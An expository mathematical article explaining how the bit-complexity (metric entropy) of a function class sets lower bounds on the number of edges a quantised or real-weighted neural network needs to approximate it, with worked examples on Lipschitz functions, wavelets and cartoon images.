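# Deep networks as encoders: what the bit-complexity of a function class implies for network size

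## What does it mean to measure a set of functions in bits?

A neural network computes a function from numbers to numbers. A computer stores the network as a finite string of bits, which records how its units are connected and the strength of each connection to some number of digits. Approximation theory, the branch of mathematics about replacing complicated functions with simpler ones, has long studied how large a network must be to come within a given error of a target function. Measuring network size in bits connects this problem to the data compression problem of how many bits it takes to describe a function. If every code needs at least a thousand bits to describe all functions of some kind to a given accuracy, then no method of building networks can approximate all of them that accurately with only five hundred bits per network.

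A single function takes no bits to describe, however complicated it is, because sender and receiver can agree beforehand that the empty message stands for it. They need bits only when there are several functions to tell apart. A bit count therefore measures a *function class*, a set C of functions that the same code has to handle, such as all functions on the interval [0,1] with slope at most 1.

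The number of bits also depends on how one measures error. Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024), in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, use the maximum norm, which is the largest gap |f(x) − g(x)| on the domain. Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks*, use the L² norm, the square root of the integral of the squared gap, so a large error on a small part of the domain counts for little. The choice of norm can determine whether the number of bits is finite. Take the functions on [0,1] that jump once from 0 to 1, at any position. In the maximum norm, two of them with different jump positions are always a distance 1 apart, so no finite code describes them all to within 0.01. In the L² norm, rounding the jump to the nearest of 5,000 evenly spaced positions achieves that accuracy with 13 bits.

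With a class and a norm fixed, an *encoder* E is any map from functions in C to bit strings of a fixed length ℓ, and a *decoder* D is any map from those strings back to functions. The *minimax code length* is the smallest ℓ for which some pair keeps the error at or below ε for every function in the class:

$$L(\varepsilon, C)=\min\Big\{\ell:\ \exists\,(E,D)\ \text{of length}\ \ell\ \text{with}\ \sup_{f\in C}\|f-D(E(f))\|\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

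The term "minimax" means that the code minimises the maximum error over the class. The definition allows the encoder to use the whole function f, not just samples of it, and to take any amount of time. A lower bound on L(ε, C) therefore holds for every practical scheme too, while an upper bound may be of no practical use.

### Covering a class with balls

The distance between two functions is the error norm of their difference, so the ball of radius ε around a function g contains the functions within ε of g. The *covering number* N(ε, C) is the smallest number of such balls that cover C, and the *metric entropy* of C is log₂ N(ε, C).

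Code length and metric entropy are the same quantity up to rounding, and the argument is short. Suppose N balls cover the class. The encoder finds a ball that contains f and sends its number, the decoder returns the centre of that ball, and ⌈log₂ N⌉ bits are enough (the brackets mean rounding up). In the other direction, a decoder that takes ℓ-bit strings has at most 2^ℓ outputs. If the code works, every f in C lies within ε of one of them, so the balls around the outputs cover C. Hence N ≤ 2^ℓ, which means ℓ is at least log₂ N. Putting the two halves together,

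$$L(\varepsilon, C)=\lceil \log_2 N(\varepsilon, C)\rceil .$$

Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, prove the same identity with the roles exchanged: the least worst-case error that m bits allow is the smallest radius at which 2^m balls cover the class. (They give the name "metric entropy" to that radius. The more common usage gives it to the logarithm of the covering number, as Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory*, do.)

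The identity is exact when the centres of the balls may be any functions. Some definitions require the centres to belong to C, and then the covering can need more balls. For example, if the class consists of just the two numbers −1 and 1, and ε is 1, a single ball centred at 0 covers both, but a covering with centres in the class needs two. Still, a covering with centres in the class never needs more balls than an unrestricted covering at half the radius, so the requirement makes no difference to the growth rates that the theory is mostly about.

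The standard way to prove a lower bound on a covering number is to find a *packing*, a collection of functions in C that are pairwise more than 2ε apart. This avoids having to rule out every possible arrangement of fewer balls. No decoder output can be within ε of two functions in the packing, because the triangle inequality would then put those two within 2ε of each other. Each function therefore needs its own code word, so a packing with M members requires at least log₂ M bits. Ou and colleagues use this argument to bound code length from below.

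### A class worked out in full

One example is the set of 1-Lipschitz functions from [0,1] to [−1,1]. Their slope is at most 1, which means |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y| for all x and y. They may have corners anywhere and need not have a formula. We measure error in the maximum norm.

To encode such a function f, we divide [0,1] into cells of width ε and draw a zigzag g that starts within ε of f(0). On each cell, g is a straight line. It rises by ε if f at the cell's right endpoint is at least as high as g at the left endpoint, and otherwise falls by ε.

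The zigzag g always stays within ε of f. Suppose the gap f − g is between −ε and ε at some grid point. Over the next cell f changes by at most ε, so its value at the next grid point is within 2ε of g's current height. If that value is above g's current height, g rises by ε, which brings the gap back to between −ε and ε. Inside the cell, g climbs at slope 1 and f cannot climb faster, so the gap never increases and stays between its values at the two ends, both of which are between −ε and ε. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the case where g falls.

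At ε = 0.01 there are 100 cells, and each takes one bit for up or down. The starting height has 100 possible values (−0.99, −0.97, ..., 0.99), so it takes 7 bits, since 2⁷ = 128. The whole code word has 107 bits. Storing the height at each grid point separately would take about 7 bits per point. The slope limit reduces this to one bit for each point after the first, because the code only needs to record whether the height goes up or down from the previous point.

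A cleverer code could not do much better. To see this, we can split [0,1] into 49 equal intervals, each about 0.0204 wide, slightly more than 2ε. On each interval we place a tent, a function that moves away from zero at slope 1 until the midpoint and then returns to zero at the same rate, pointing either up or down. The 49 choices are independent, so they give 2⁴⁹ functions, about 560 trillion, all in the class. Any two of these functions differ on at least one interval, where one peaks at about 0.0102 and the other reaches a low of about −0.0102. They are therefore more than 0.02 apart, which makes the collection a packing, so every code needs at least 49 bits.

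So the true code length at ε = 0.01 is between 49 and 107 bits. At ε = 0.005, the same two constructions give bounds of 99 and 208 bits. The upper bound is still about twice the lower bound, and both grow like 1/ε. Ou and colleagues prove a lower bound of C/ε for this same class, but they don't specify the constant C.

### What halving the error costs

The *optimal exponent* compresses this growth into one number:

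$$\gamma^*(C)=\sup\big\{\gamma:\ L(\varepsilon,C)\ \text{grows no faster than}\ \varepsilon^{-1/\gamma}\ \text{as}\ \varepsilon\to 0\big\}$$

Halving the error multiplies the number of bits needed by 2 to the power 1/γ\*. For the class just worked out, γ\* is 1, so the number of bits doubles. Because the definition uses the reciprocal of γ\*, a larger exponent means a simpler class. Equivalently, as Elbrächter and colleagues point out, the best error achievable with B bits falls roughly like B to the power −γ\*.

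They also list the exponents of many standard classes, and Mao and Xu give the rate for smooth functions of several variables. A few of these, turned into the cost of halving the error:

| Class | Optimal exponent γ\* | Bits multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Two derivatives in L², one variable | 2 | about 1.4 |
| Slope at most 1, one variable | 1 | 2 |
| Bounded total variation, one variable | 1 | 2 |
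| Two derivatives in L², ten variables | 1/5 | 32 |
| Slope at most 1, ten variables | 1/10 | 1,024 |

The two rows about slope are for the maximum norm, and the others are for L².

The exponent is a crude measure because constant and logarithmic factors do not affect it. The code that stores every grid height from scratch uses on the order of (1/ε) log₂(1/ε) bits and the zigzag code uses about 1/ε, yet both have the exponent corresponding to γ\* = 1. Finding the actual memory needed at a particular ε requires the code length itself.

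At the other extreme are families of functions with a fixed number of parameters. Elbrächter and colleagues analyze the functions 1 − e^(−θx) on [0,1], with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.01 in the maximum norm, their bounds put the covering number between 32 and 52, so a code needs five or six bits. Halving the error adds about one bit, whereas it doubled the total for the slope class. The number of bits grows too slowly for any finite exponent to describe, so γ\* is infinite for such a family.

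### Where the bit counts come from

Andrey Kolmogorov began counting functions this way in the mid-1950s, partly to study which functions of several variables one can build by composing functions of fewer variables. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's long survey, *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959), set out the theory systematically. Their ε-entropy is the logarithm of a covering number, and their ε-capacity is the logarithm of a packing number. In the 1990s David Donoho turned these counts into a minimax theory of compression, first in a 1993 article and then in *Unconditional bases and bit-level compression*. The theory yielded a limit on how well sums of wavelets and similar building blocks can approximate a class of functions.

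*Data Compression and Harmonic Analysis* (Donoho, Vetterli and colleagues, 1998) reviews Shannon's rate-distortion theory alongside Kolmogorov's. Shannon's theory assumes a random source with a known probability distribution and counts the bits needed to keep the average error small. The minimax theory uses no probabilities and requires one code to approximate every function in the class to within ε, including rare and awkward ones. It does not address how well typical functions can be encoded.

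Bölcskei, Grohs, Kutyniok and Petersen applied the minimax theory to neural networks in their 2018 paper. Elbrächter and colleagues then extended the theory to the activation function most common in this literature and to networks that get deeper as the error shrinks.

### A network as a code word

The networks in question are *feedforward*: their units, or nodes, sit in layers, and signals pass only from one layer to the next. Each node takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function ρ, the *activation function*. The last layer leaves out ρ. With K layers the network computes

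$$\Phi(x)=W_K\,\rho\big(W_{K-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1(x)))\big),\qquad W_k(x)=A_kx+b_k .$$

The entries of the matrices A are the *edge weights*, one for each connection between nodes, and the entries of the vectors b are the *node weights*, or biases. The *depth* K is the number of layers after the input, and the *width* is the number of nodes in the largest layer. Bölcskei and colleagues define the *connectivity* M as the number of nonzero edge weights. Elbrächter and colleagues also count nonzero biases, which changes M by at most a constant factor once idle nodes are removed. The usual activation function is the *ReLU*, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

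A small example is the function 2ρ(x) − 4ρ(x − ½) + 2ρ(x − 1), where ρ is the ReLU. Its graph is a tent that rises with slope 2 from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second. The network that computes it has depth 2, width 3 and connectivity 6, with three edges of weight 1 into the hidden layer and three edges of weights 2, −4 and 2 out of it. The second way of counting also includes the two nonzero biases and gives 8.

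A ReLU network can also represent the zigzag. The hidden layer has one node for each grid cell, and node k computes max(0, x − kε) for k from 0 to 99. The outgoing weight of the first node is 1 or −1, the initial direction. Every later weight is 2 where the zigzag turns from down to up, −2 where it turns from up to down, and 0 where it keeps its direction. The bias of the output node is the starting height. The network has depth 2 and at most 200 nonzero edge weights, and someone who knows the layout can rebuild it from the 107 bits. A general-purpose file that uses 32 bits per edge weight would need up to 6,400 bits for the edges alone.

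Bits are the right unit because the number of weights alone does not limit how much information a network can store. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (Lanthaler, 2024) draws this distinction in a setting where the inputs are functions. Choosing the best weights for a function f acts as an encoder, and running the network with those weights acts as a decoder. If the weights are arbitrary real numbers, the code word is a list of numbers with unlimited digits, and with some specially designed activation functions, a network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. If the weights together can take only 2^B settings, the code word has B bits, and a network of fixed size can no longer approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely, whatever its activation function.

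The central idea is that a network with finitely many bits is a code word for the function it computes. Suppose a finite family of networks contains, for every f in a class C, at least one network within ε of f. If we number the networks, the number of a suitable network encodes f with error at most ε, so the numbers must have at least L(ε, C) bits. Ou and colleagues prove this for any finite set of approximating functions, whether or not they are networks. For the class with slope at most 1 and ε = 0.01, a family that 48 bits can index fails to approximate at least one function to within ε, however deep the networks are and however anyone trains them. A short code for a class does not by itself guarantee that small networks can approximate it, because a decoder can be any map, while a network has to compute its output through layers of weighted sums. But the lower limit holds for every architecture,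 and turning it into a minimum number of weights requires working out how many bits each weight, and its position in the network, can carry.

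## How do bit counts limit approximation by sparse sums?

The network theory closely follows the argument behind Donoho's limit for sums of wavelets and similar building blocks. Sums are easier to analyse than networks, but both arguments count the bits needed to describe an approximation. A term's coefficient corresponds to a network weight, and its place in the list of building blocks corresponds to an edge's position.

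A *dictionary* D is a countable list of functions φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. An *M-term approximation* of f is a weighted sum of M of them, where both the elements and the coefficients may depend on f. The smallest error that M terms allow, in the L² norm, is

$$\Gamma_M(f)=\inf_{|I|=M,\ (c_i)}\Big\|f-\sum_{i\in I}c_i\varphi_i\Big\| .$$

Being free to choose the elements can greatly reduce the number of terms needed. The functions on [0,1] that jump once from 0 to 1, approximated in the Haar basis, again provide an example. This basis contains the constant function 1 and, at each level j = 0, 1, 2, ..., another 2^j functions. Each of those is a positive block followed by an equal negative block, on an interval of width 2^(−j). At each level, only the function whose interval contains the jump can contribute, because f is constant on the other intervals. The constant and one function from each of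 the first 12 levels, 13 terms in total, reduce the error to 1/128, which is below 0.01. *Linear approximation*, which always uses the first M elements of the list, needs the constant and every function in those levels, 4,096 terms in total, to guarantee the same accuracy.

The natural score for a dictionary on a class C is the largest γ for which the worst M-term approximation error over C falls at least as fast as M^(−γ), but some dictionaries have an infinite score on every class.

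### One term for everything

*Optimal Approximation with Sparse Neural Networks and Applications* (Hong, 2021) gives the example of a dictionary that contains every finite sum of sines and cosines with rational coefficients. There are countably many such sums, so they can be listed, and Fourier analysis shows that they come arbitrarily close to any function in L². A single dictionary term can therefore approximate any f to any accuracy. The score is infinite whether C contains smooth functions or very rough ones, so it gives no information about C.

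The trouble is that the index of that one term can hold unlimited information. The 2⁴⁹ tent functions from the packing above show how much. In the maximum norm, no dictionary element is within 0.01 of two of them, so approximating each that closely with a single element, with coefficient 1, takes 2⁴⁹ different elements, and at least one of these has an index of 2⁴⁹ or more. Writing that index down takes at least 49 bits, which is the lower bound we already had for any code. Counting terms just hides the bits. (Some specially designed activation functions create a similar paradox for networks.)

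Donoho's remedy was *polynomial-depth search*, which restricts an M-term approximation to the first π(M) elements of the dictionary, where π is a polynomial, such as M², fixed for the whole class C. The *effective rate* is the largest γ for which the worst error over C falls at least as fast as M^(−γ) for some polynomial π.

This restriction is mild for the dictionaries people actually use. To approximate a jump to within 1/M, the Haar basis needs functions on intervals about 1/M² wide, and those come about M² places down the list. But the list of trigonometric sums loses its advantage, because any reasonably rich class contains functions for which the single element that would approximate them well is too far down the list to be used.

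The definitions also bound the coefficients. Bölcskei and colleagues require them to stay below a fixed constant, while Elbrächter and colleagues let them grow as fast as π(M). The latter note that earlier definitions had no such bound, and that they add it for technical reasons, because they later turn the coefficients into network weights. The limit on the effective rate does not depend on this bound.

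### Counting the bits of a sum

Suppose that, for every f in C, a sum of M terms from the first π(M) elements approximates f with error at most a constant times M^(−γ). In their proof, Elbrächter and colleagues encode each of these sums as a bit string.

If π(M) is M^k, each index takes about k log₂ M bits, so M indices take about kM log₂ M bits.

The coefficients need more care because a dictionary element may have a very large norm, in which case a tiny rounding error in its coefficient causes a large error in the sum. The encoder avoids this with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, a standard procedure that replaces the M chosen elements with at most M mutually orthogonal functions of norm 1 that can form the same sums. By Pythagoras, the squares of the approximation's new coefficients with respect to these functions add up to its squared norm. That norm stays below a fixed bound because the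 theory assumes that C is compact, which implies that finitely many balls of any given radius cover it.

The encoder then rounds each new coefficient to a multiple of M^(−(γ+1/2)). Using Pythagoras again, M rounding errors of this size change the sum by at most

$$\sqrt{M}\cdot M^{-(\gamma+1/2)}=M^{-\gamma},$$

which is no worse than the order of the error already there. The number of possible rounded values is proportional to M^(γ+1/2), so each coefficient takes about (γ + ½) log₂ M bits. The decoder knows the dictionary. It looks up the M elements, repeats the orthogonalisation and adds up the terms.

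With 1,000 terms, a search depth of M² and γ = 1, an index takes about 20 bits. A coefficient takes about 15 if its possible values span an interval of length 1. The whole sum then takes about 35,000 bits.

In general the code reaches an error of order M^(−γ) with on the order of M log M bits. Written in terms of the error, its length is of order ε^(−1/γ) log(1/ε), and the optimal exponent ignores the logarithm. If γ were larger than γ\*(C), this code would be shorter than the class allows. So, for every dictionary D,

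$$\gamma^{\mathrm{eff}}(C,D)\le\gamma^*(C).$$

Hong credits this theorem to Donoho's 1993 article and to later work by Philipp Grohs. It applies even to a dictionary designed for C, since the encoder and decoder can agree on any dictionary beforehand. When the two sides are equal, C is *optimally representable* by D.

The proof also shows why the search depth has to be polynomial. With 2^M elements to choose from, each index could take M bits and the whole sum about M² bits. The same argument would then only limit the rate to 2γ\*.

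For an individual class, the bit count can be much larger than necessary. The 13 Haar terms for a jump have indices up to 4,096, so storing the indices alone takes 13 × 12 = 156 bits, although 13 bits are enough to locate the jump.

### Looking for cubes inside a class

The limit is only useful to someone who knows γ\*(C), or at least an upper bound on it. Any particular code for C bounds γ\* from below. To bound it from above, one needs large packings, and Donoho's method is to look for them in hypercubes. A hypercube of dimension m and side δ is the set of functions

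$$f_0+\sum_{i=1}^m \xi_i\psi_i,\qquad \xi_i\in\{0,1\},$$

where the ψ_i are orthogonal and each has norm δ. All 2^m corners have to belong to C.

Two corners that differ in k of the ξ_i are δ√k apart. Most pairs differ in about half of the ξ_i, so they are about δ√(m/2) apart. For any one corner, at most about 2^(0.812m) of the 2^m corners differ from it in a quarter of the ξ_i or fewer. We can therefore pick corners one at a time, discard those too close to each pick, and end up with at least 2^(0.18m) corners, any two of which differ in more than a quarter of the ξ_i. These are more than δ√m/2 apart, so a code with error δ√m/4 needs at least 0.18m bits. Hong gets the same kind of bound from Shannon's theory, which implies that a code describing m coin flips with far fewer than m bits gets a fixed fraction of them wrong on average.

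Most classes contain cubes of higher dimension when the sides are shorter. In Donoho's terminology, C contains a *copy of ℓ₀^p* if it contains cubes with sides δ shrinking to zero and dimensions m of at least a constant times δ^(−p), for some p between 0 and 2. The bits needed are then of order δ^(−p), at an error of order δ√m = δ^(1−p/2). Eliminating δ gives a code length of at least order ε^(−2p/(2−p)), and so

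$$\gamma^*(C)\le\frac{2-p}{2p}=\frac1p-\frac12 .$$

Hong requires the dimensions of the cubes to include every whole number from some point on, a condition that, as Hong points out, Donoho's original definition overlooked. This doesn't seem to be necessary for the exponent alone, since a code that is too short for even one sequence of errors shrinking to zero already rules out a larger γ.

The notation refers to sequences whose entries, sorted by size, fall off like n^(−1/p). Suppose the coefficients of f in an orthonormal basis fall off this way, and we keep the M largest. The squares of the rest add up to order M^(1−2/p), so the error is of order M^(−(1/p−1/2)). The exponent is the same as in the upper bound from the cubes.

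Donoho's 1993 article, *Unconditional bases are optimal bases for data compression and for statistical estimation*, gives a general case where the two sides match. A basis is *unconditional* for a class if shrinking a function's coefficients, or changing their signs, never takes the function out of the class (up to a constant factor in its norm). If a function f in the class has m coefficients of size at least δ, we can shrink each of those to either δ or 0 and set the rest to 0 without leaving the class, so the class also contains an m-dimensional cube. The article proves that an orthogonal basis with this property is optimal for compressing, recovering and statistically estimating functions in the class.

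That article measured compression by the number of coefficients kept. After several readers asked about bits, Donoho showed in *Unconditional bases and bit-level compression* that the result also holds when compression is measured in bits. Rounding all the coefficients to a uniform grid and applying run-length coding, which records the length of each run of zeros, is enough to make the number of bits grow at nearly the best possible rate.

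### Cartoon images

Images with sharp edges show the method at work. Hong, following a proof that Donoho published in 2001, considers images on the unit square that equal 1 inside a closed curve and 0 outside. The curve has radius r(θ) in the direction θ from some centre, and its slope r′ changes gradually:

$$|r'(\theta_1)-r'(\theta_2)|\le K|\theta_1-\theta_2|^{\beta-1},\qquad 1<\beta\le 2 .$$

A larger β means a smoother edge. For β = 2, the condition limits how fast the slope can change.

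We start with a disc of radius ¼ and divide its edge into m equal arcs. On each arc the edge can either stay where it is or bulge outward slightly, like the petal of a flower. The slope condition limits the height of a petal to order m^(−β). Its width is of order 1/m, so its area is of order m^(−(β+1)). The function that equals 1 on a petal and 0 elsewhere has a norm equal to the square root of that area, which means δ is of order m^(−(β+1)/2). Petals don't overlap, so these functions are orthogonal, and all 2^m flowers are images in the class. Solving for m gives m of order δ^(−2/(β+1)), hence p = 2/(β+1) and

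$$\gamma^*\le\frac{\beta+1}{2}-\frac12=\frac{\beta}{2}.$$

Hong proves that the bound is sharp using *wedgelets*, squares that a straight line divides into a black part and a white part. About m wedgelets of side 1/m cover the edge, and about as many larger plain squares fill the rest of the image. Inside each wedgelet, the edge deviates from a straight line by order m^(−β), so the total area with the wrong colour is also of order m^(−β). The L² error is the square root of this, m^(−β/2).

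Bölcskei and colleagues work with a larger class of *cartoon-like functions*, which can vary smoothly on either side of the edge. This class has the same exponent, β/2.

### Which dictionary for which class?

The table lists the exponents of several classes, with dictionaries that achieve them. For many such dictionaries, a small subnetwork can approximate each element, so networks can reach the same rates.

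| Class | Optimal exponent γ\* | Optimal dictionary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besov ball, smoothness s, d variables | s/d | Wavelets | Bölcskei and colleagues; Elbrächter and colleagues |
| m derivatives in L², one variable | m | Fourier or wavelets | Elbrächter and colleagues |
| Bounded variation, one variable | 1 | Haar | Elbrächter and colleagues |
| Cartoon-like images, edge smoothness β | β/2 | Curvelets or shearlets | Elbrächter and colleagues; Bölcskei and colleagues |
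| Modulation space M_p, 1 ≤ p < 2 | 1/p − 1/2 | Wilson basis (Gabor type) | Elbrächter and colleagues |

A Besov ball contains functions with s derivatives in an averaged sense, where s can be fractional. An index p determines the kind of average, and a small p allows roughness concentrated in a few places. The exponent s/d doesn't depend on p, but the class must be compact in L², which on a bounded domain requires s/d > 1/p − 1/2. Both papers state a similar condition, without the d and with a second index q in place of p, but compactness depends on p rather than q.

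The Fourier basis approximates functions well when their roughness is spread evenly, but poorly when it is concentrated, as at a jump. The Fourier coefficients of a jump decay like 1/n, so even the best M terms leave an error of order M^(−1/2). The optimal error for functions of bounded variation is of order M^(−1), which the Haar basis achieves because few of its elements overlap any given jump.

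In two dimensions, wavelets have a similar problem with edges. At the scale 2^(−j), about 2^j wavelets touch an edge, each with a coefficient of order 2^(−j). If we keep all of them down to some scale, the error with M terms is of order M^(−1/2), however smooth the edge is. For β = 2 the optimal exponent is 1, so halving the error takes four times as many wavelets but only about twice as many elements from an optimal dictionary. Curvelets and shearlets do better because they are long and thin and come in many orientations. In the versions suited to edge smoothness β, an element of length h has a width of about h^β, which is roughly how far such an edge deviates from a straight line over that length.

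Modulation spaces contain signals that are sparse in time and frequency together. A *Gabor system* consists of copies of one window function, shifted in time and frequency, and a Wilson basis combines such copies into an orthonormal basis. The table gives the exponent for M_p as 1/p − 1/2. Elbrächter and colleagues mistakenly print the reciprocal, but their entry for the Segal algebra, the case p = 1, is 1/2, which agrees with the table.

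The modulation entry also needs an extra condition. The elements of a Wilson basis all have about the same norm in M_p, however high their frequency, and any two are √2 apart in L². A ball in M_p therefore contains infinitely many functions a fixed distance apart, so no finite code can describe every function in it to within a small error. The exponent applies once we also require the part of each function beyond the first n basis elements to shrink at least as fast as some small power of 1/n. Polynomial-depth search then works too, because the elements beyond place π(M) contribute too little to matter.

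## How does a class's bit count set a minimum network size?

Storing a network takes bits for its wiring and its weights, just as storing a sum of dictionary elements took bits for the elements' indices and coefficients. Bölcskei and colleagues write each network as a string of bits and prove their limit for networks in much the same way as Donoho's limit for sums. If small networks could approximate every function in a class, these strings would be shorter than the class's minimax code length, which is impossible.

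The proof starts with a rule that takes a function f from the class C and an error ε, and returns a network within ε of f. Bölcskei and colleagues call the rule **Learn**, but it need not involve training or data. It can use the whole of f and any amount of computation. The only restriction is that the weights must be *quantised*. A network has K bits per weight if all its weights come from a list of at most 2^K numbers. The list must be the same for every f. With 16 bits, for example, Ou and colleagues use a list of all numbers with a sign, two binary digits before the point and 13 after it.

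Any such rule is an encoder whose code words are networks, so if we write the networks as bit strings, the longest has at least L(ε, C) bits. This holds for every way of measuring the error and for every activation function, even one designed for the class, as long as the encoder and decoder use the same one, fixed in advance. We still need to find how long the string is for a network with M edges.

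### Writing a network as a string

Let d be the number of inputs and M' = M + d. Before encoding the network, we remove everything that has no effect on the output. We delete any node with no outgoing edges, except the output node. If a layer has no incoming edges, its nodes produce constants, so we can delete all the layers before it. The remaining network has at most M' layers and, counting the inputs, at most 2M' nodes. We number these nodes and write down five things in order.

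| Part of the string | How the encoder writes it | Bits, at most | With M' = 1,024 and K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | M ones, then a zero | M' | 1,024 |
| Number of layers | Binary number | log₂ M' | 10 |
| Number of inputs, size of each layer | Binary numbers | (M' + 1)(log₂ M' + 1) | 11,275 |
| Wiring | For each node, the numbers of the nodes it feeds, then a block of zeros | 3M'(log₂ M' + 1) | 33,792 |
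| Weights | For each node, its bias and the weights of its outgoing edges | 3M'K | 49,152 |

The table assumes that M' is a power of 2. For other values, we can round the logarithms up. The decoder can find where each part ends because the earlier parts determine the lengths of the later ones. Writing M as a row of ones uses more bits than necessary, but it lets the decoder read M without any other information. Since a code needs strings of a fixed length, the encoder pads the shorter ones with zeros.

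Adding up the rows gives the total in the paper,

$$5M'+4M'\log_2 M'+2\log_2 M'+1+3M'K .$$

In the example this is 95,253 bits, of which 49,152 record the values of the weights and almost as many, 46,101, describe the architecture and wiring. The constants are larger than necessary. The factor 3 in the last two rows allows for up to 2M' nodes, but at most M' + 1 can remain after the clean-up, so a factor of 2 would be enough.

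Sums of dictionary elements needed a limit on search depth because an index far down the list can hold any amount of information, but networks need no such limit. Elbrächter and colleagues point out that a network with M weights and no idle nodes has at most M layers of at most M nodes each. A weight therefore has on the order of M³ possible positions, and recording its position takes at most about 3 log₂ M bits.

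### From string length to number of edges

Now suppose that a rule uses K = ⌈c log₂(1/ε)⌉ bits per weight, for some constant c. Suppose also that it never needs more than a constant times ε^(−1/γ) edges, for some γ larger than the optimal exponent γ\*(C). Then log₂ M' is at most of order log(1/ε), and the whole string has at most on the order of

$$\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma}\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. Choose a number ν between γ\*(C) and γ. A logarithm grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, so the length of the string is at most of order ε^(−1/ν). But ν is larger than γ\*(C), which by definition is the largest exponent that any code for the class can achieve. This is a contradiction, so

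$$\sup_{f\in C} M(\mathrm{Learn}(\varepsilon,f))\notin O\big(\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma}\big)\qquad\text{for every }\gamma>\gamma^*(C).$$

The connectivity, or number of edges, cannot grow more slowly than ε^(−1/γ) for any γ above γ\*(C). For the functions on [0,1] with slope at most 1, γ\* is 1, so the number of edges cannot stay below a constant times ε^(−0.99).

The same count also gives a minimum network size at a particular error. When ε is one millionth, every code for the slope class needs at least 499,999 bits, by the packing argument with tent functions. With 16 bits per weight, a network with M' = 4,096 fits into 413,721 bits, which is too few. So whatever the rule, at least one function in the class requires a network with 4,096 edges or more.

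The zigzag network for that error has up to two million edges, about 500 times as many. Much of the gap arises because the string uses about 100 bits to encode each edge, while the zigzag network uses those bits to convey only about one bit per grid cell. The bit count does not rule out networks that convey more information per weight.

### Rounding real weights

So far the weights have been quantised, but most approximation theorems use real weights. For these, the best approximation rate per edge does not, in general, contain any information about the complexity of the class (Bölcskei, Grohs, Kutyniok and Petersen, 2017, *Memory-Optimal Neural Network Approximation*). To extend the limit to real weights, one has to show that rounding them to a moderate number of digits adds little error.

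Let η be the largest change in the output that we can tolerate. Bölcskei and colleagues prove a lemma showing that, for some whole number m, rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of η^m changes the network's output by at most η. The lemma assumes that the network has a fixed depth L, that its number of edges and the size of its weights are both at most η^(−k) for some fixed k, and that its inputs come from a bounded region. It also assumes that the activation function is either Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, or differentiable with a derivative that grows no faster than a polynomial. The number m depends on k, L, the activation function and the size of the region, but not on η or the individual weights.

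The proof follows the error from layer to layer. For a Lipschitz activation function, let e_ℓ be the largest error in the output of any node in layer ℓ. It has two sources, the rounding of that layer's own weights and the error that arrives from the layer before:

$$e_\ell\le C_\rho\,C_W\big(S_{\ell-1}\,\eta^m+\eta^{-k}\,e_{\ell-1}\big).$$

Here C_ρ bounds the slope of the activation function, C_W is the number of weights, and S_(ℓ−1) is the largest signal that leaves the previous layer, or 1 if all the signals are smaller. All of these grow at most like a fixed power of 1/η, so each layer multiplies the error by at most such a power. After L layers the error is at most η^(m−r), where r depends on the depth but not on m. Taking m = r + 1 makes this bound η.

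There are about 2η^(−(m+k)) multiples of η^m between −η^(−k) and η^(−k), so specifying one of them takes about (m + k) log₂(1/η) bits. This is the order of K that the bound on connectivity allows.

The condition on the activation function rules out, for example, a step that jumps from 0 to 1. However many digits we keep, a rounding error can flip the output of a step node whose input is close enough to the jump.

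Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, use a version of the lemma that gives actual numbers. Take a ReLU network of width at most W and depth at most L, with weights between −B and B for some B ≥ 1 and inputs between 0 and 1. If we keep b binary digits after the point, the output changes by at most

$$L\,(W+1)^L\,B^{L-1}\,2^{-b}.$$

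By this formula, a network with width 100, weights up to 2 and a tolerance of 0.01 needs 22 digits at depth 2 and 86 at depth 10. The number of digits grows roughly in proportion to the depth, which is why Bölcskei and colleagues keep the depth fixed as the error shrinks. Elbrächter and colleagues let the depth of their ReLU networks grow like a power of log M. The number of bits per weight is then a power of log(1/ε), and such factors don't change the optimal exponent either.

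This many digits is enough for every network of the given size, though a particular network may need far fewer. Ou and colleagues have sharper results on precision for the slope class.

### The theorem for real weights

The effective rate of networks has the same definition as that of dictionaries, except that M now counts edges and the restrictions are different: the networks have some fixed depth, and their weights stay below some polynomial in M. Bölcskei and colleagues write it as γ with the subscript NN and prove that, on a bounded domain and for every activation function that meets the conditions of the lemma,

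$$\gamma^{\mathrm{eff}}_{NN}(C,\rho)\le\gamma^*(C).$$

The proof combines the two previous results. If networks achieved a rate γ above γ\*(C), then every f in the class would have a network with on the order of ε^(−1/γ) edges and error at most 2ε/3. Rounding the weights would add at most ε/3 to the error. This would give a rule that produces quantised networks with error at most ε and too few edges, which we have just ruled out.

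The limit for networks is the same as for dictionaries, although a layered network has little in common with a sum of wavelets. As with dictionaries, equality means that the class is optimally representable, in this case by networks with that activation function.

The paper also states the result as a "strong converse": for every γ above γ\*(C) and every constant c, the worst error over the class is at least c M^(−γ) for infinitely many M. This lower bound tends to zero as M grows, so Bölcskei and colleagues are misleading when they introduce the result as showing that the error stays bounded away from zero. Larger networks can still approximate the class as closely as one likes, but the worst error can't shrink at a rate of M^(−γ) for any γ above γ\*(C).

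The words "infinitely many" come from the definition of γ\*. A class's code length might grow quickly over some ranges of ε and slowly over others, and the exponent reflects only the fast growth. If the code length grows steadily, as it does for the slope class, the argument works for every sufficiently large M.

### The zigzag network

The slope class also shows that networks can reach the limit. With n = 1/ε grid cells, the zigzag network described earlier computes

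$$g(x)=a+s\,\rho(x)+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}c_k\,\rho\!\left(x-\tfrac{k}{n}\right),\qquad s=\pm1,\quad c_k\in\{-2,0,2\},$$

where ρ is the ReLU, a is the starting height, s is the initial slope and c_k is the change in slope at the grid point k/n.

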